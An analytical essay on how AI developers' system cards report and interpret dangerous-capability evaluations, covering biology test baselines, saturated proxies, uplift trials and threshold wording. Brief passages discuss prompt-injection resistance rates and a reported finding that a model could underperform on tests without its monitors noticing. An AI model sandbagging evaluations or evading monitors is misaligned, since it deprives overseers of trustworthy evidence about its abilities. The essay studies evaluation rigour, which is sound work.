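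When testers attack a model's safeguards, extra attempts lower its score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often Astra resisted prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads. Resistance per query rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. This gain matters more when an attacker can try many times. If every attempt were independent, a model at 96.23% would hold out through 100 attempts about 2% of the time, and a model at 99.79% about 81% of the time. For one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in every attempt.

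### Better than whom?

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) shows how much a claim can depend on its baseline. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, the test has 322 questions, often with an image, about what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment or what to do next. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg's 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, cites an average score of 22.1% for expert virologists who had internet access and answered questions in their own specialities. Anthropic uses that average as its cut-off for "notable" capability on the test.

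Current models score far above the experts' 22.1%. TakeOverBench lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48%, and in September 2026 Anthropic reported 55% for Opus 5, 59% for Mythos 5 and 58% for Mythos 5.1. These scores don't show that Mythos 5.1 is more than twice as good a virologist as the experts, because SecureBio wrote the questions to be hard to answer by searching the web, and a virologist at work can examine the sample, ask a colleague and repeat the experiment. The scores do make it hard to argue that the models lack the kind of practical knowledge the test covers. A cut-off of 22.1% also no longer separates one new model from another.

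Small differences above the cut-off mean very little. Anthropic had just updated the test to suit newer models. Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 by 59% to 56% on the old version but lost by 59% to 55% on the new one. Anthropic is right not to consider these differences meaningful, since a score near 58% on 322 questions has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

Anthropic's RNA design test has a more demanding baseline. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, has given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic set a lower cut-off at an average score above the 75th percentile of these people, and a higher one at an average above the best of them. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, over eight attempts, passed the lower cut-off and that its prediction score also exceeded the 90th percentile. One attempt beat the best person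 at prediction. Anthropic concluded that the model "matches the top US labor-market performers" on this kind of task. That conclusion is reasonable if "top performers" means roughly the best tenth, but if it means the best person, only one of the eight attempts supports it.

In a related test on viral shells used in gene therapy, Anthropic had no human results to compare with, so it compared Mythos 5.1 with a simple application of ESM-2, a program trained on protein sequences. Mythos 5.1 did better. This is evidence that the model contains information that a standard tool doesn't, but it doesn't show how the model compares with a specialist.

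The baseline is often the developer's own previous model. Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 on chemical and biological tests, three weeks after finding modest gains in Mythos 5.1 over Mythos 5 and Opus 5. Modest gains compound, so five successive gains of 5% add up to about 28%. If the developer misjudged the earlier model, the comparison also carries that mistake over to the new one.

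The way a test is built can also favour the new model. For one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI used prompts from attacker programs that it had instructed to break its past models, so those models naturally did worse than Astra. OpenAI explains this in the card. It also took half of the prompts from an attacker that it had kept out of Astra's training, which is a good way to check whether Astra had merely learned to recognise familiar attacks. The comparison with older models still favours Astra, though.

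The least informative scores have neither a baseline nor a cut-off. In 2025 OpenAI argued that its models lacked dangerous cyber capabilities partly because they could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level hacking exercises. AI Lab Watch points out that OpenAI's Deep Research solved 70% of these exercises without internet access, and that OpenAI never stated what score would be sufficient. Nobody outside the company could therefore tell how far 70% was below the cut-off.

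### Why low and high scores carry different weight

Most tests of dangerous capabilities are proxies, tasks that testers can run safely and that are easier than causing the harm itself. Ho and Berg argue that a poor result on the biology tests is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a good result is highly ambiguous. A model that can't answer questions about laboratory work will not be much help to someone doing it, but one that answers them well may still fail at the many things the questions leave out.

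Failing an easy proxy test can be much stronger evidence about whether a model has a dangerous ability than passing it. Suppose that 99% of models with the ability would pass the test, and that 60% of models without it would pass too. Someone who initially puts the chance that a model has the ability at 20% should lower that estimate to under 1% if the model fails, but raise it only to about 29% if the model passes.

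In 2025, Anthropic called a group of hacking exercises effective rule-out tests, on the grounds that a model without the basic skills they tested was unlikely to run an operation by itself or help an expert much. This argument is sound as long as models keep failing the exercises. Once a model passes, the developer can no longer use them to rule out those risks, but it has gained little evidence that the model is dangerous.

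Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can set only a lower bound on a model's abilities. A success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure may just mean that the testers didn't find the right method, so a low score is reassuring only if the testers drew out what the model can do. Ho and Berg are mainly concerned with the next step, from skill on the test to real danger, where a high score is alarming only if the test resembles the real task. The two arguments seem opposed at first, but both can be right because they are about different steps.

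Barnett and Thiergart add that for misuse, testers only need to be better than attackers at finding a model's abilities, not to find all of them. Testers can have advantages such as access to versions without safety training. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart thought this possible in principle but did not believe that existing tests achieved it. They are more pessimistic about models that act against their developers, since such a model might use abilities that no tester had found, or underperform on purpose. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in tests without its monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the result is evidence that the model can do this, not that it tends to.

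Some tests are much closer proxies for reality than others. LAB-Bench, which the research organisation FutureHouse designed to measure usefulness in ordinary biology, includes a task where the model must spot errors inserted into published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble the ones people make, and note that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. They consider the VCT substantially more informative because it targets practical knowledge that textbooks leave out.

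Automatic grading can make a test score understate or overstate what a model can do. Anthropic plans to retire a DNA design test on which Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for only one of ten targets. The test's grader may reject some approaches that would work and accept others that would fail biologically. A low score on such a test is therefore weaker evidence of inability than a low score usually is.

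### When the test runs out

Only low scores on a proxy test are useful, because they give reassurance, and strong models no longer get them once the test is saturated. In the card for Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote of its LAB-Bench test that it "no longer consider[ed] it a valid rule-out evaluation". In the next card, for Claude 4, Anthropic used the test again and reported that its models were below the cut-off. AI Lab Watch noticed that the new card didn't mention the earlier judgement.

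There may be an innocent explanation, such as that Anthropic had raised the cut-off or included the test only for continuity. But without a sentence of explanation, a reader who came to the Claude 4 card first would have taken the result as some evidence of safety, when Anthropic had already decided that it could not serve as a rule-out.

The problem was already widespread in June 2025. Ho and Berg looked at the three public biology tests that developers reported most often and found that two were largely saturated and only the VCT still had room for higher scores. On most of the tests they plotted, models had gone from scoring below human experts in early 2023 to scoring clearly above them. Automatically graded question sets like these made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

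Developers now say more openly when a test is too easy for recent models. OpenAI has dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models saturate them, and it warns readers not to compare most scores across its cards. Anthropic has stopped running the automated AI research tests on which recent models beat the highest human baselines. For the RNA task, it added two measures that better distinguish recent models, the median design and the predictions for the top 5% of sequences. It has not set cut-offs for either measure.

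In a simulated influence campaign described in the Mythos 5.1 card, a version of the model without the usual safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as "inconclusive" because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both reasons are fair, but if a high score is inconclusive, the test can only provide evidence that the model lacks the ability. To find out whether the model has it, Anthropic would need a harder test or one with real people.

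### The dispute over the 2025 reports

Stein-Perlman's main complaint, published in June 2025, was that developers mostly did not explain how they got from their published results, which often looked strong, to the conclusion that their models were safe enough. His examples from biology and chemistry were the reports on three leading models.

| Model | Developer's conclusion | Published results | What Stein-Perlman found missing |
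|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | "On the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, so still below High | Four tests: one near saturation, the others at or above expert level | Why these scores fall short of the threshold |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Does not consistently or completely help users through the key bottleneck stages | Six multiple-choice tests | A comparison with people, and the results of the open-ended probing that Google DeepMind mentions |
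| Claude Sonnet 4 | Below the level that calls for stronger safeguards | Various tests, many with cut-offs | What most cut-offs mean, and which tests decided the matter |

The o3 wording, "on the cusp", is the most puzzling. OpenAI must have had some idea of where the threshold lay on its tests to know that the model was just short of it, but it published no such point. The scores alone would also fit a model that had already crossed the threshold. The phrase did work as a forecast of what OpenAI would soon decide. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI executives expected coming models to reach the High level.

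Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which had stronger safeguards. Stein-Perlman replied that a model weaker than Opus 4 can still be dangerous. He also called two of the Claude 4 cut-offs absurd. Ho and Berg had trouble with one of these, which came from a trial with human participants. Anthropic set this cut-off at five times a 25% baseline, or 125%, and did not state whether scores could exceed 100%.

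These three reports were among the most detailed available, which is why Reed and colleagues chose them for their study.

One reader who replied to Stein-Perlman reported having found previously unknown software flaws with Sonnet 4, and took this as proof that the developers' hacking tests understated the model's abilities. Another thought very high cut-offs were probably necessary, because the tests require little long-term memory and no learning on the job, so models are less useful in practice than their scores suggest. But this reader could not see why Anthropic would then treat Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and Sonnet 4 as not. A third asked who decides what a good test is, which Stein-Perlman's post does not settle.

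In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic conceded that it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift". It said that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model and that it had funded longer studies of laboratory skills. This is an honest statement of uncertainty, but the card doesn't include the probabilistic model or its inputs.

Ho and Berg examined the biology tests of eight developers in the same month and found most of the non-public tests impossible to interpret. They accept that developers have to withhold some details for safety, but argue that this doesn't explain every omission, since disclosing the possible range of a score would pose little danger. They also warn that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result brings extra work and restrictions.

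Ho and Berg nevertheless thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in applying stronger safeguards to Opus 4, because it was plausible enough that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, even though the tests were not strong evidence of this. They took seriously the sceptics' objections that written tests don't measure hands-on skill and barely cover the difficulty of getting a suitable laboratory. But they thought sceptics may overstate the importance of hands-on skill, and noted that many people already have access to laboratories.

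The two analyses agree more than their tone suggests. High scores on weak tests are enough for a developer to say that it can't rule out a danger, but they give almost no support for saying that a model remains below a threshold, which takes much more evidence. By this standard, Anthropic had good support for its cautious decision on Opus 4, but it did not publish the argument that its more relaxed decision on Sonnet 4 needed.

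### What the 2026 cards explain

Anthropic now explains much more about how it gets its biology scores. For the RNA task, it gives the number of attempts, the time allowed, the computing resources and the instructions to human participants. It also reports a separate condition that lets the model study eight graded attempts by an earlier model and work for up to 24 hours instead of two. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure under that condition. Readers can therefore see how much one choice of elicitation affects the scores, which was rarely possible in 2025.

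The meaning of the cut-offs is still only partly clear. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks with a cut-off of 0.80, and Anthropic took the results together as evidence that the model "may" have crossed CB-1. The model also passed cut-offs on the tests relevant to CB-2, but Anthropic regards passing them as necessary but not sufficient for reaching that threshold. Failing would have been a reason to place the model below CB-2, but no published score would have forced the conclusion that it had reached CB-2, so after a pass the decision is left to expert judgement.

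OpenAI's wording on Astra became more definite within a month. In early August, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. In the card of 3 September, it stated that the model meets the threshold, specifying that Astra can find and exploit new flaws "with the right tools and access". That phrase makes the elicitation part of the claim by showing that OpenAI is describing a well-equipped model rather than one that was only asked a question.

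The complaint about missing explanations persists. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) asked in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* what higher number would have made Anthropic decide that Mythos 5.2 had crossed CB-2. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic's card, as he quotes it, gives the increase but no cutoff. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on CB-2 and thinks such judgements usually turn out well, though he calls them "vibes". He worries that someone will eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and he is not convinced that these tests would reveal it in advance.

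## Uplift trials and the phrase "meaningful uplift"

A threshold like CB-1 describes how much a model helps somebody. An uplift trial comes closer to measuring this than a question set does, because it tests people rather than a model on its own. The published trials are good evidence that recent models help people write better technical plans, but most are too small to show by how much, and none would justify a claim that a model gives "no meaningful uplift".

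### How a trial works

Testers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about, usually science students or biologists without weapons experience, and divide them into groups. The control group can use only the internet, while the other group can also use the model, often in a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Everyone gets the same task and the same amount of time, which has ranged from 16 hours to eight weeks. Experts then grade the work against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer has to cover. Some rubrics also list critical failures, mistakes that would each ruin the whole effort.

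The control group gets internet access because that is the easiest alternative to reach, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Other resources given to the control group can change the result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with models did much better than novices without them on every set of computer-based biology tasks except one, for which both groups received the key scientific paper. On that set, the control group averaged 0.58 and the model users averaged 0.53, probably because nobody needed help finding the paper.

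Testers can state the result as a difference or as a ratio. Rises from 5% to 10% and from 45% to 90% are both doublings, but the differences are 5 points and 45 points. In the same study of novices, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a difference of 12 points and a ratio of about 3.5. The study's headline figure of 4.16 times "more accurate" is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Whenever a model helps, the odds ratio is larger than the ratio of the accuracies.

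Control groups may also get help from AI. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) warns that search engines now include AI-written text, that controls may use a chatbot at home in the evening, and that participants who know each other may swap advice. This narrows the gap between the groups, so the trial tends to understate uplift. In its cards for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic set out to measure uplift against the tools of 2023, but its controls searched the internet as it was when the trials ran.

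### The Claude Opus 4 trial

For the May 2025 Opus 4 system card, Anthropic gave groups of 8–10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, compared with 42% ± 11% for people using Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% ± 13% for those using Opus 4. Anthropic reports the ratios to the control score as 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

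Anthropic judged that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk at acceptable levels, and that a ratio of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, within the acceptable range. Anthropic still called the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the level of danger that requires stronger safeguards, and it activated them.

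The Opus 4 group came close to the lower cut-off, a ratio of 2.8. With controls at 25%, reaching it required a score of 70%, and the group scored 63%. The same score would have passed if the controls had averaged 22%, since 63 ÷ 22 is 2.86. In a control group of eight, one person scoring 24 points lower would have reduced the average from 25% to 22%.

How uncertain the ratio is depends on what "± 13%" means, and Anthropic's account of the trial doesn't define it. Suppose first that it is half the width of a 95% confidence interval for the group's average. The standard first-order method turns each margin into a fraction of its average, squares the fractions, adds them and takes the square root:

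- for the controls, 13 ÷ 25 = 0.52
- for the Opus 4 group, 13 ÷ 63 = 0.21
- together, √(0.52² + 0.21²) = 0.56

The ratio is therefore uncertain by about 56% of 2.53, or 1.4 either way, which gives a range of about 1.1 to 3.9.

The margins could instead be standard deviations, which describe how widely participants' scores were spread. An average varies less than a single score, so each margin would have to be divided by the square root of the group's size to get the standard error, which describes the uncertainty of the average. For a group of eight, a margin of 13 points becomes 4.6. The margins could also be standard errors already, which would have to be roughly doubled to get a 95% interval.

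| Meaning of ± 13 points | 95% range for the ratio | 95% range for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Half-width of a 95% interval | 1.1 to 3.9 | 20 to 56 points |
| Standard deviation, eight people per group | 1.5 to 3.5 | 25 to 51 points |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 2 to 74 points |

The range for the ratio in the last row uses logarithms because the simple method gives a lower end below zero, which is impossible for this ratio. With groups this small, a stricter calculation would somewhat widen the standard-deviation and standard-error ranges.

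All three ranges for the difference stay above zero, so the trial is good evidence that Opus 4 helped people write better plans. But all three ranges for the ratio contain 2.8, so the trial can't show whether the uplift was above or below the cut-off. Anthropic's refusal to rule out the danger fits these results much better than simply stating that 2.53 is less than 2.8 would have.

Anthropic was more definite about Sonnet 4, concluding that it did not meet the bar. If the margins are half-widths, the simple method gives a range of about 0.7 to 2.7, just under the cut-off, but the logarithmic method puts the upper end at about 3.0. Anthropic had also tested an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was "likely less capable" than the released model. It planned more testing, which it did not expect to change its decision. The trial alone supports this conclusion less well than it supports the more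 cautious one about Opus 4.

The upper cut-off puzzled Ho and Berg because five times a baseline of 25% is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, the largest possible ratio from that baseline is 4. The alternative cut-off, a raw uplift of 0.8, is also out of reach if it means a difference of 80 percentage points, because 25 + 80 is 105. Under these assumptions, the trial could place a model in the acceptable range or the unclear middle, but never in the dangerous range. A control group at 20% and a perfect score with the model would exactly meet both cut-offs, so Anthropic may have expected a lower baseline than it got.

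Every participant's plan also had at least one critical failure. The ratio of 2.53 therefore compares the quality of plans that would all have failed as written. An attacker could notice and fix some of the mistakes, but the trial doesn't show how often.

### Later trials of written work

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a harder trial with Claude Opus 4.5, in which PhD-level biologists wrote a laboratory protocol for a demanding virology task. Anthropic had registered in advance that a ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18, would count as an important signal. The group using Opus 4.5 met neither threshold, with a ratio of 1.97 and an average of 5.8 critical failures, but with about ten people per group, the trial was too small to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

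This trial also shows that a ratio can understate a gain. Participants had four days, compared with two in the equivalent Opus 4 trial, and the extra time helped the controls too. Dividing the model users' reported scores by the reported ratios gives control scores of about 0.27 in the Opus 4 trial and 0.34 in the Opus 4.5 trial. The ratio of model users' scores to controls' scores rose only from 1.82 to 1.97, while the difference between their scores grew by almost half, from 0.22 to 0.33.

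Anthropic ran a similar trial for Mythos Preview, with six controls, ten people using Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve using Mythos Preview. In five further runs, the model worked alone. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card's risk chapter, reports average scores ranging from 0.27 for the controls to 0.68 for the model alone. The ratio of about 2.5 between them doesn't measure human uplift, because no person took part in the runs that averaged 0.68.

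People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using Opus 4.6. This is limited evidence that Mythos Preview helps more, because the card also reports a better average for the older Opus 4.5 (5.6) than for Opus 4.6. That may be because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, or because the groups were too small for a reliable comparison. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, as did the best one written with Opus 4.6. The best results may matter more than the average when the danger depends on the few most capable attackers.

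An average of 4.3 critical failures would have met the cut-off that Anthropic registered for Opus 4.5. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic lowered the cut-off to fewer than 1.8, on the grounds that the task concerns a known and published protocol. There is a case for the change. If all 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent, which is unrealistic, only about 0.6% of protocols would contain none at the old cut-off of 4.5, compared with about 15% at 1.8. A model could therefore have met the old cut-off with protocols that almost never work. Anthropic had warned that it might revise the cut-off, but its account of the new trial doesn't mention the old number, so readers have to compare the two cards to learn that the model would have met it. The change probably had little practical effect, because Anthropic now counted the trial as evidence about known weapons and was already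 applying the safeguards for those.

The trials in the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 are harder to assess because Anthropic reports "significant uplift" without giving the scores. Seven PhD chemists worked with the model and three with the internet alone. Even groups this small can produce a statistically significant result. If all seven model users outscored all three controls, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 120. But "significant" can also mean "large", and without the scores, outside readers can't tell which Anthropic meant.

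Anthropic's strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might be near CB-2 came from an exercise without an internet-only group. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI, had access to the model and 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, and Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had "nullified" the specialists' advantage.

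If specialist knowledge made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the generalists would occur in 4 of the 20 possible orderings, or 20% of the time. The result fits the claim, but a comparison with only three teams on each side could easily miss a moderate advantage. Nobody measured how far ahead the specialists would have been without the model. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, two specialist teams did slightly better than three generalist teams, and Anthropic concluded that generalists largely overcome the gap. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Their view is useful, but it is an opinion about what a control group would have done.

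The September card for Mythos 5.1 gives no result for an internet-only group in any trial. Anthropic says it may omit uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the trials take a lot of effort and are unlikely to change the assessment. Few other developers have published trials. In a July 2025 comparison of seven companies, the Future of Life Institute listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

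### A randomised trial in the laboratory

A better written plan does not guarantee better laboratory work, which *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested directly. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks modelled the steps of producing a virus, and the assessors did not know who had used a model.

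Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with model access cutting the success rate by about three-quarters, more than doubling it, or anything in between. A rough calculation puts the difference between about 9 percentage points worse and 6 points better with models.

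Model users did better on some other measures. In the cell culture task, 69% of them succeeded against 55% of controls, which just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant, at 80% against 63%. This comparison is less secure because people who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of the other. Model users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help raises success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

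They concluded that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures but brought a "modest performance benefit". The wording is careful, but the claim of a modest benefit rests largely on analyses they chose after the trial. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and model users' belief that the models were helping them fell between the second and eighth weeks.

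Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give reasons to doubt some readers' conclusion that the result proved hands-on skill is the real barrier. With colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, they reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks for one of the tasks. The original analysis counted 56 model users as having requested the correct materials, of whom only 12 (21%) succeeded. But many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on step may have been as high as 41%.

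The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. Their finding can't show that the people who went wrong early would otherwise have succeeded. Still, the null result partly reflects the weaknesses of mid-2025 models, and a developer who cited it to reassure readers about a late-2026 model would be relying on evidence about much weaker systems.

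### Three findings behind "no uplift"

A developer who writes that a trial found no uplift may mean that the difference was not statistically significant, that it was too small to matter, or that the trial was too weak to detect a difference. These meanings support very different conclusions about risk.

The main result of the wet-lab trial was not statistically significant, which means that a difference that large would appear fairly often by chance even if the model had no effect. The result is also consistent with the model doubling the success rate. Anthropic mentions a 2023 experiment that found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with models and plans written with the internet alone. Anthropic treats its own 2025 trials as an update to that result because models had improved so much since then.

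To claim that a difference is too small to matter, someone has to decide how large a difference would matter and then show that the real one is smaller. Statistical significance doesn't settle this. With 5,000 people in each group, a rise in the success rate from 50% to 53% would be statistically significant but trivial for many purposes. A rise from 20% to 50% could matter a great deal, but it would not be significant with only ten people in each group.

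A weak test can miss even a large effect. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and saw no evidence of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well on the basic protocols, including the people without the model, so the model had little room to help. Anthropic rightly said that the pilot gave no strong evidence either way. The wet-lab trial had the opposite weakness, because the full sequence was so hard that nearly everyone failed with or without a model.

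OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, published in January 2024, is an early example of how wording can blur these findings. Hong and colleagues list it as a study of written planning and information retrieval, not laboratory work. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a "mild uplift", although the gains it measured were not statistically significant. Because "mild" describes the size of an effect, a reader would naturally assume that OpenAI had found a small but real effect, when the trial had not firmly established that there was any.

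### What counts as "meaningful"

The cards attach no number to "meaningful," although it sounds like a claim about practical importance. In September 2025, Anthropic explained that its stronger safeguards cover models when it cannot rule out their potential to "meaningfully uplift threat actors." Two months later, it called Opus 4.5 "meaningfully more helpful" to trial participants than earlier models, but still concluded in the same paragraph that the model had not crossed the next threshold.

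The summary of the Mythos 5.1 card also uses "meaningfully help" where CB-1 has "significantly help". Anthropic probably intends no difference. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading many models already gave "significant help" to people trying to make new weapons, simply by making them more productive. It said that this was not the danger it had in mind and that it would probably revise the wording, which it later did for CB-2.

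The closest thing to a numerical definition of "meaningful uplift" is the pair of cut-offs from the Opus 4 trial. Anthropic said they came from its threat analysis, but the card doesn't show how that analysis led to 2.8 rather than 2 or 4. Such a number has to depend on how many people would try as well as on plan quality, because six extra successes per hundred novices would hardly matter if nobody tried and could be disastrous if hundreds did.

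### What an equivalence test would require

An equivalence test is a standard statistical method for showing that a difference is too small to matter. Before seeing any data, researchers set a margin, which is the largest effect they would ignore. After the trial, they calculate the range of effects that fits the results, and they may claim equivalence only if the whole range lies inside the margin. For a safety claim, only the upper end of the range matters, because a model that makes attackers less effective doesn't add risk.

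An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. A developer who runs a small trial with an ordinary significance test is likely to find no significant difference even if the model helps. In an equivalence test, the small trial produces a wide range that extends beyond the margin, so the developer can't claim that the model provides no meaningful uplift.

With a margin of 2.8, Opus 4 fails the test however the plus-or-minus is read. The upper end of the interval in the wet-lab trial is 2.62, so the models would narrowly pass with a margin of 2.8 and fail with a margin of 2. But the researchers tested for a benefit, not for equivalence, and Anthropic devised the 2.8 figure for scores on written plans. Nobody should therefore choose a margin now because it gives the answer they prefer.

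Trials need to be large when success is rare. Suppose that 6.6% of people succeed without a model, as in the wet-lab trial, and that the model makes no difference. Researchers would need about 175 people in each group, more than twice as many as Hong and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate. They would need about 700 per group to rule out a 50% increase.

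Even a large trial can find no effect if its task is bad, so researchers would also have to show that real help improves results on the task, for example by giving a third group access to a human specialist. Participants in the model group would need to be good at using the model, they would have to use the current model without refusals, and the control group would have to avoid AI. If any of these conditions failed, the trial could show that the two groups performed equivalently without showing that the model is harmless.

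*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot study, argues that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies because no "go/no-go" decision currently depends on a single answer. It recommends that researchers describe how AI changes what people do instead. Rodriguez and colleagues' work supports part of this argument, since they learned more from notebooks and transcripts than the main success rates could show. But developers do compare uplift with cut-offs when they choose safeguards, and that requires knowing how far the number can be trusted.

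*STREAM (ChemBio)* more modestly calls for developers to state what an uplift experiment does and doesn't have enough statistical power to show, which would suit both sides. The Opus 4 system card could have done this in one sentence by stating that the trial found a clear benefit but was too small to show whether the benefit was above or below 2.8.

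## How many results become one determination

An uplift trial gives one result among many, and other tests of the same model often support the opposite conclusion. Anthropic and OpenAI settle these conflicts by judgement, without a formula, so two careful people could reach different determinations from the same results.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on three sets of tasks that bear on CB-1, its threshold for known weapons. The model passed the cut-offs on two sets, scoring 0.802 and 0.872 against a cut-off of 0.80 on the long virology tasks, and missed the cut-off on the third, a DNA design test. It also passed a cut-off on each of the two tests that bear on CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Yet Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and determined that it did not cross CB-2, so something other than the scores must have decided both questions.

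### Four ways of combining results

Sometimes one kind of test determines the conclusion. OpenAI placed its GPT-5.6 models below the Critical level for cyber because the two it named, Sol and Terra, could find flaws and pieces of exploits but could not carry out a whole attack on a hardened target by themselves. One failure can be enough because the threshold requires a complete attack. The reasoning is easy to check, since OpenAI disclosed which failure it relied on, but it holds only if the testers tried hard enough to make the models succeed.

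A developer can also weigh all the results together. OpenAI did this when it determined in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was Critical for cyber, citing public and private benchmarks together with experts' findings. It published the evidence but not how much weight it gave each part.

A developer can also compare the new model with an earlier one, as Anthropic did when it judged that Claude Opus 4.8 did not go beyond Claude Mythos Preview. A comparison saves a great deal of testing. Readers can usually see that the developer has made one, but to check it they have to go back to the earlier model's card.

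Finally, a developer can rely on expert judgement. *CB Threat Models*, an outside commentary, lists limitations that kept Mythos Preview below CB-2, including poor calibration about how complex an experiment should be. Experts can notice such weaknesses when an automatic grader would miss them. But readers can't reproduce an expert's impression, and they rarely learn how serious a weakness must be to keep a model below the threshold.

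Most determinations mix these approaches, so it helps to know which results counted. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate headings for the tests used to assess High biological capability, the tests used to assess Critical capability, and "additional informational assessments". *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several tests that the company calls exploratory. In one, which uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis.

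This sorting is an improvement on a long list of scores. It would be better if OpenAI had fixed the categories before seeing the results, because otherwise a test with a worrying result could end up under the informational heading.

### Four verdicts and the burden of proof

The wording of a determination depends partly on who has to prove what. Four phrases are common, and inconclusive evidence affects each of them very differently.

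| Verdict | What the developer claims | What happens when the evidence is inconclusive | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Does not reach" | On balance, the model is below the threshold | The model can still count as below, and critics have to show otherwise | Opus 5 and CB-2 |
| "Ruled out" | The evidence excludes a crossing | The developer has to find more evidence or drop the claim | Claude Opus 4 and the need for protections beyond its new ones |
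| "Cannot rule out" | The evidence does not exclude a crossing | The verdict applies, whether or not the model has the capability | Astra and Critical cyber capability in August 2026 |
| "Treated as" | The model gets the safeguards for a crossing | The capability question can stay open, and the developer has to show that the safeguards work | ChatGPT agent and High biological capability |

Suppose two companies have the same evidence about their models, and it leaves a 10% chance that each model has crossed a threshold. A company that goes by the likelier answer would write that its model "does not reach" the threshold, while one that wants to be 95% sure before excluding a crossing would write that it "cannot rule out" one. A reader would be mistaken to conclude from this wording that the second model is more dangerous.

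"Cannot rule out" therefore describes the state of the evidence, including gaps that have nothing to do with the model. More testing could make the phrase unnecessary even if the model's capabilities stayed the same. "Treated as" describes which safeguards the company chose. Anthropic's transparency site says that Claude Sonnet 5.5 received the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". A company that already runs those protections on other models may find it easier to extend them to one more than to investigate whether it needs them. The phrase can therefore apply both to a model that has almost certainly crossed the threshold and to one that probably hasn't.

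A safety framework can connect the two phrases. In 2025, Anthropic required stronger protections if a model reached a capability threshold or if the company had not determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" one, so uncertainty alone was enough to require them. Without such a rule, a company could admit that it cannot rule out a danger and leave its safeguards unchanged.

### Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May 2025

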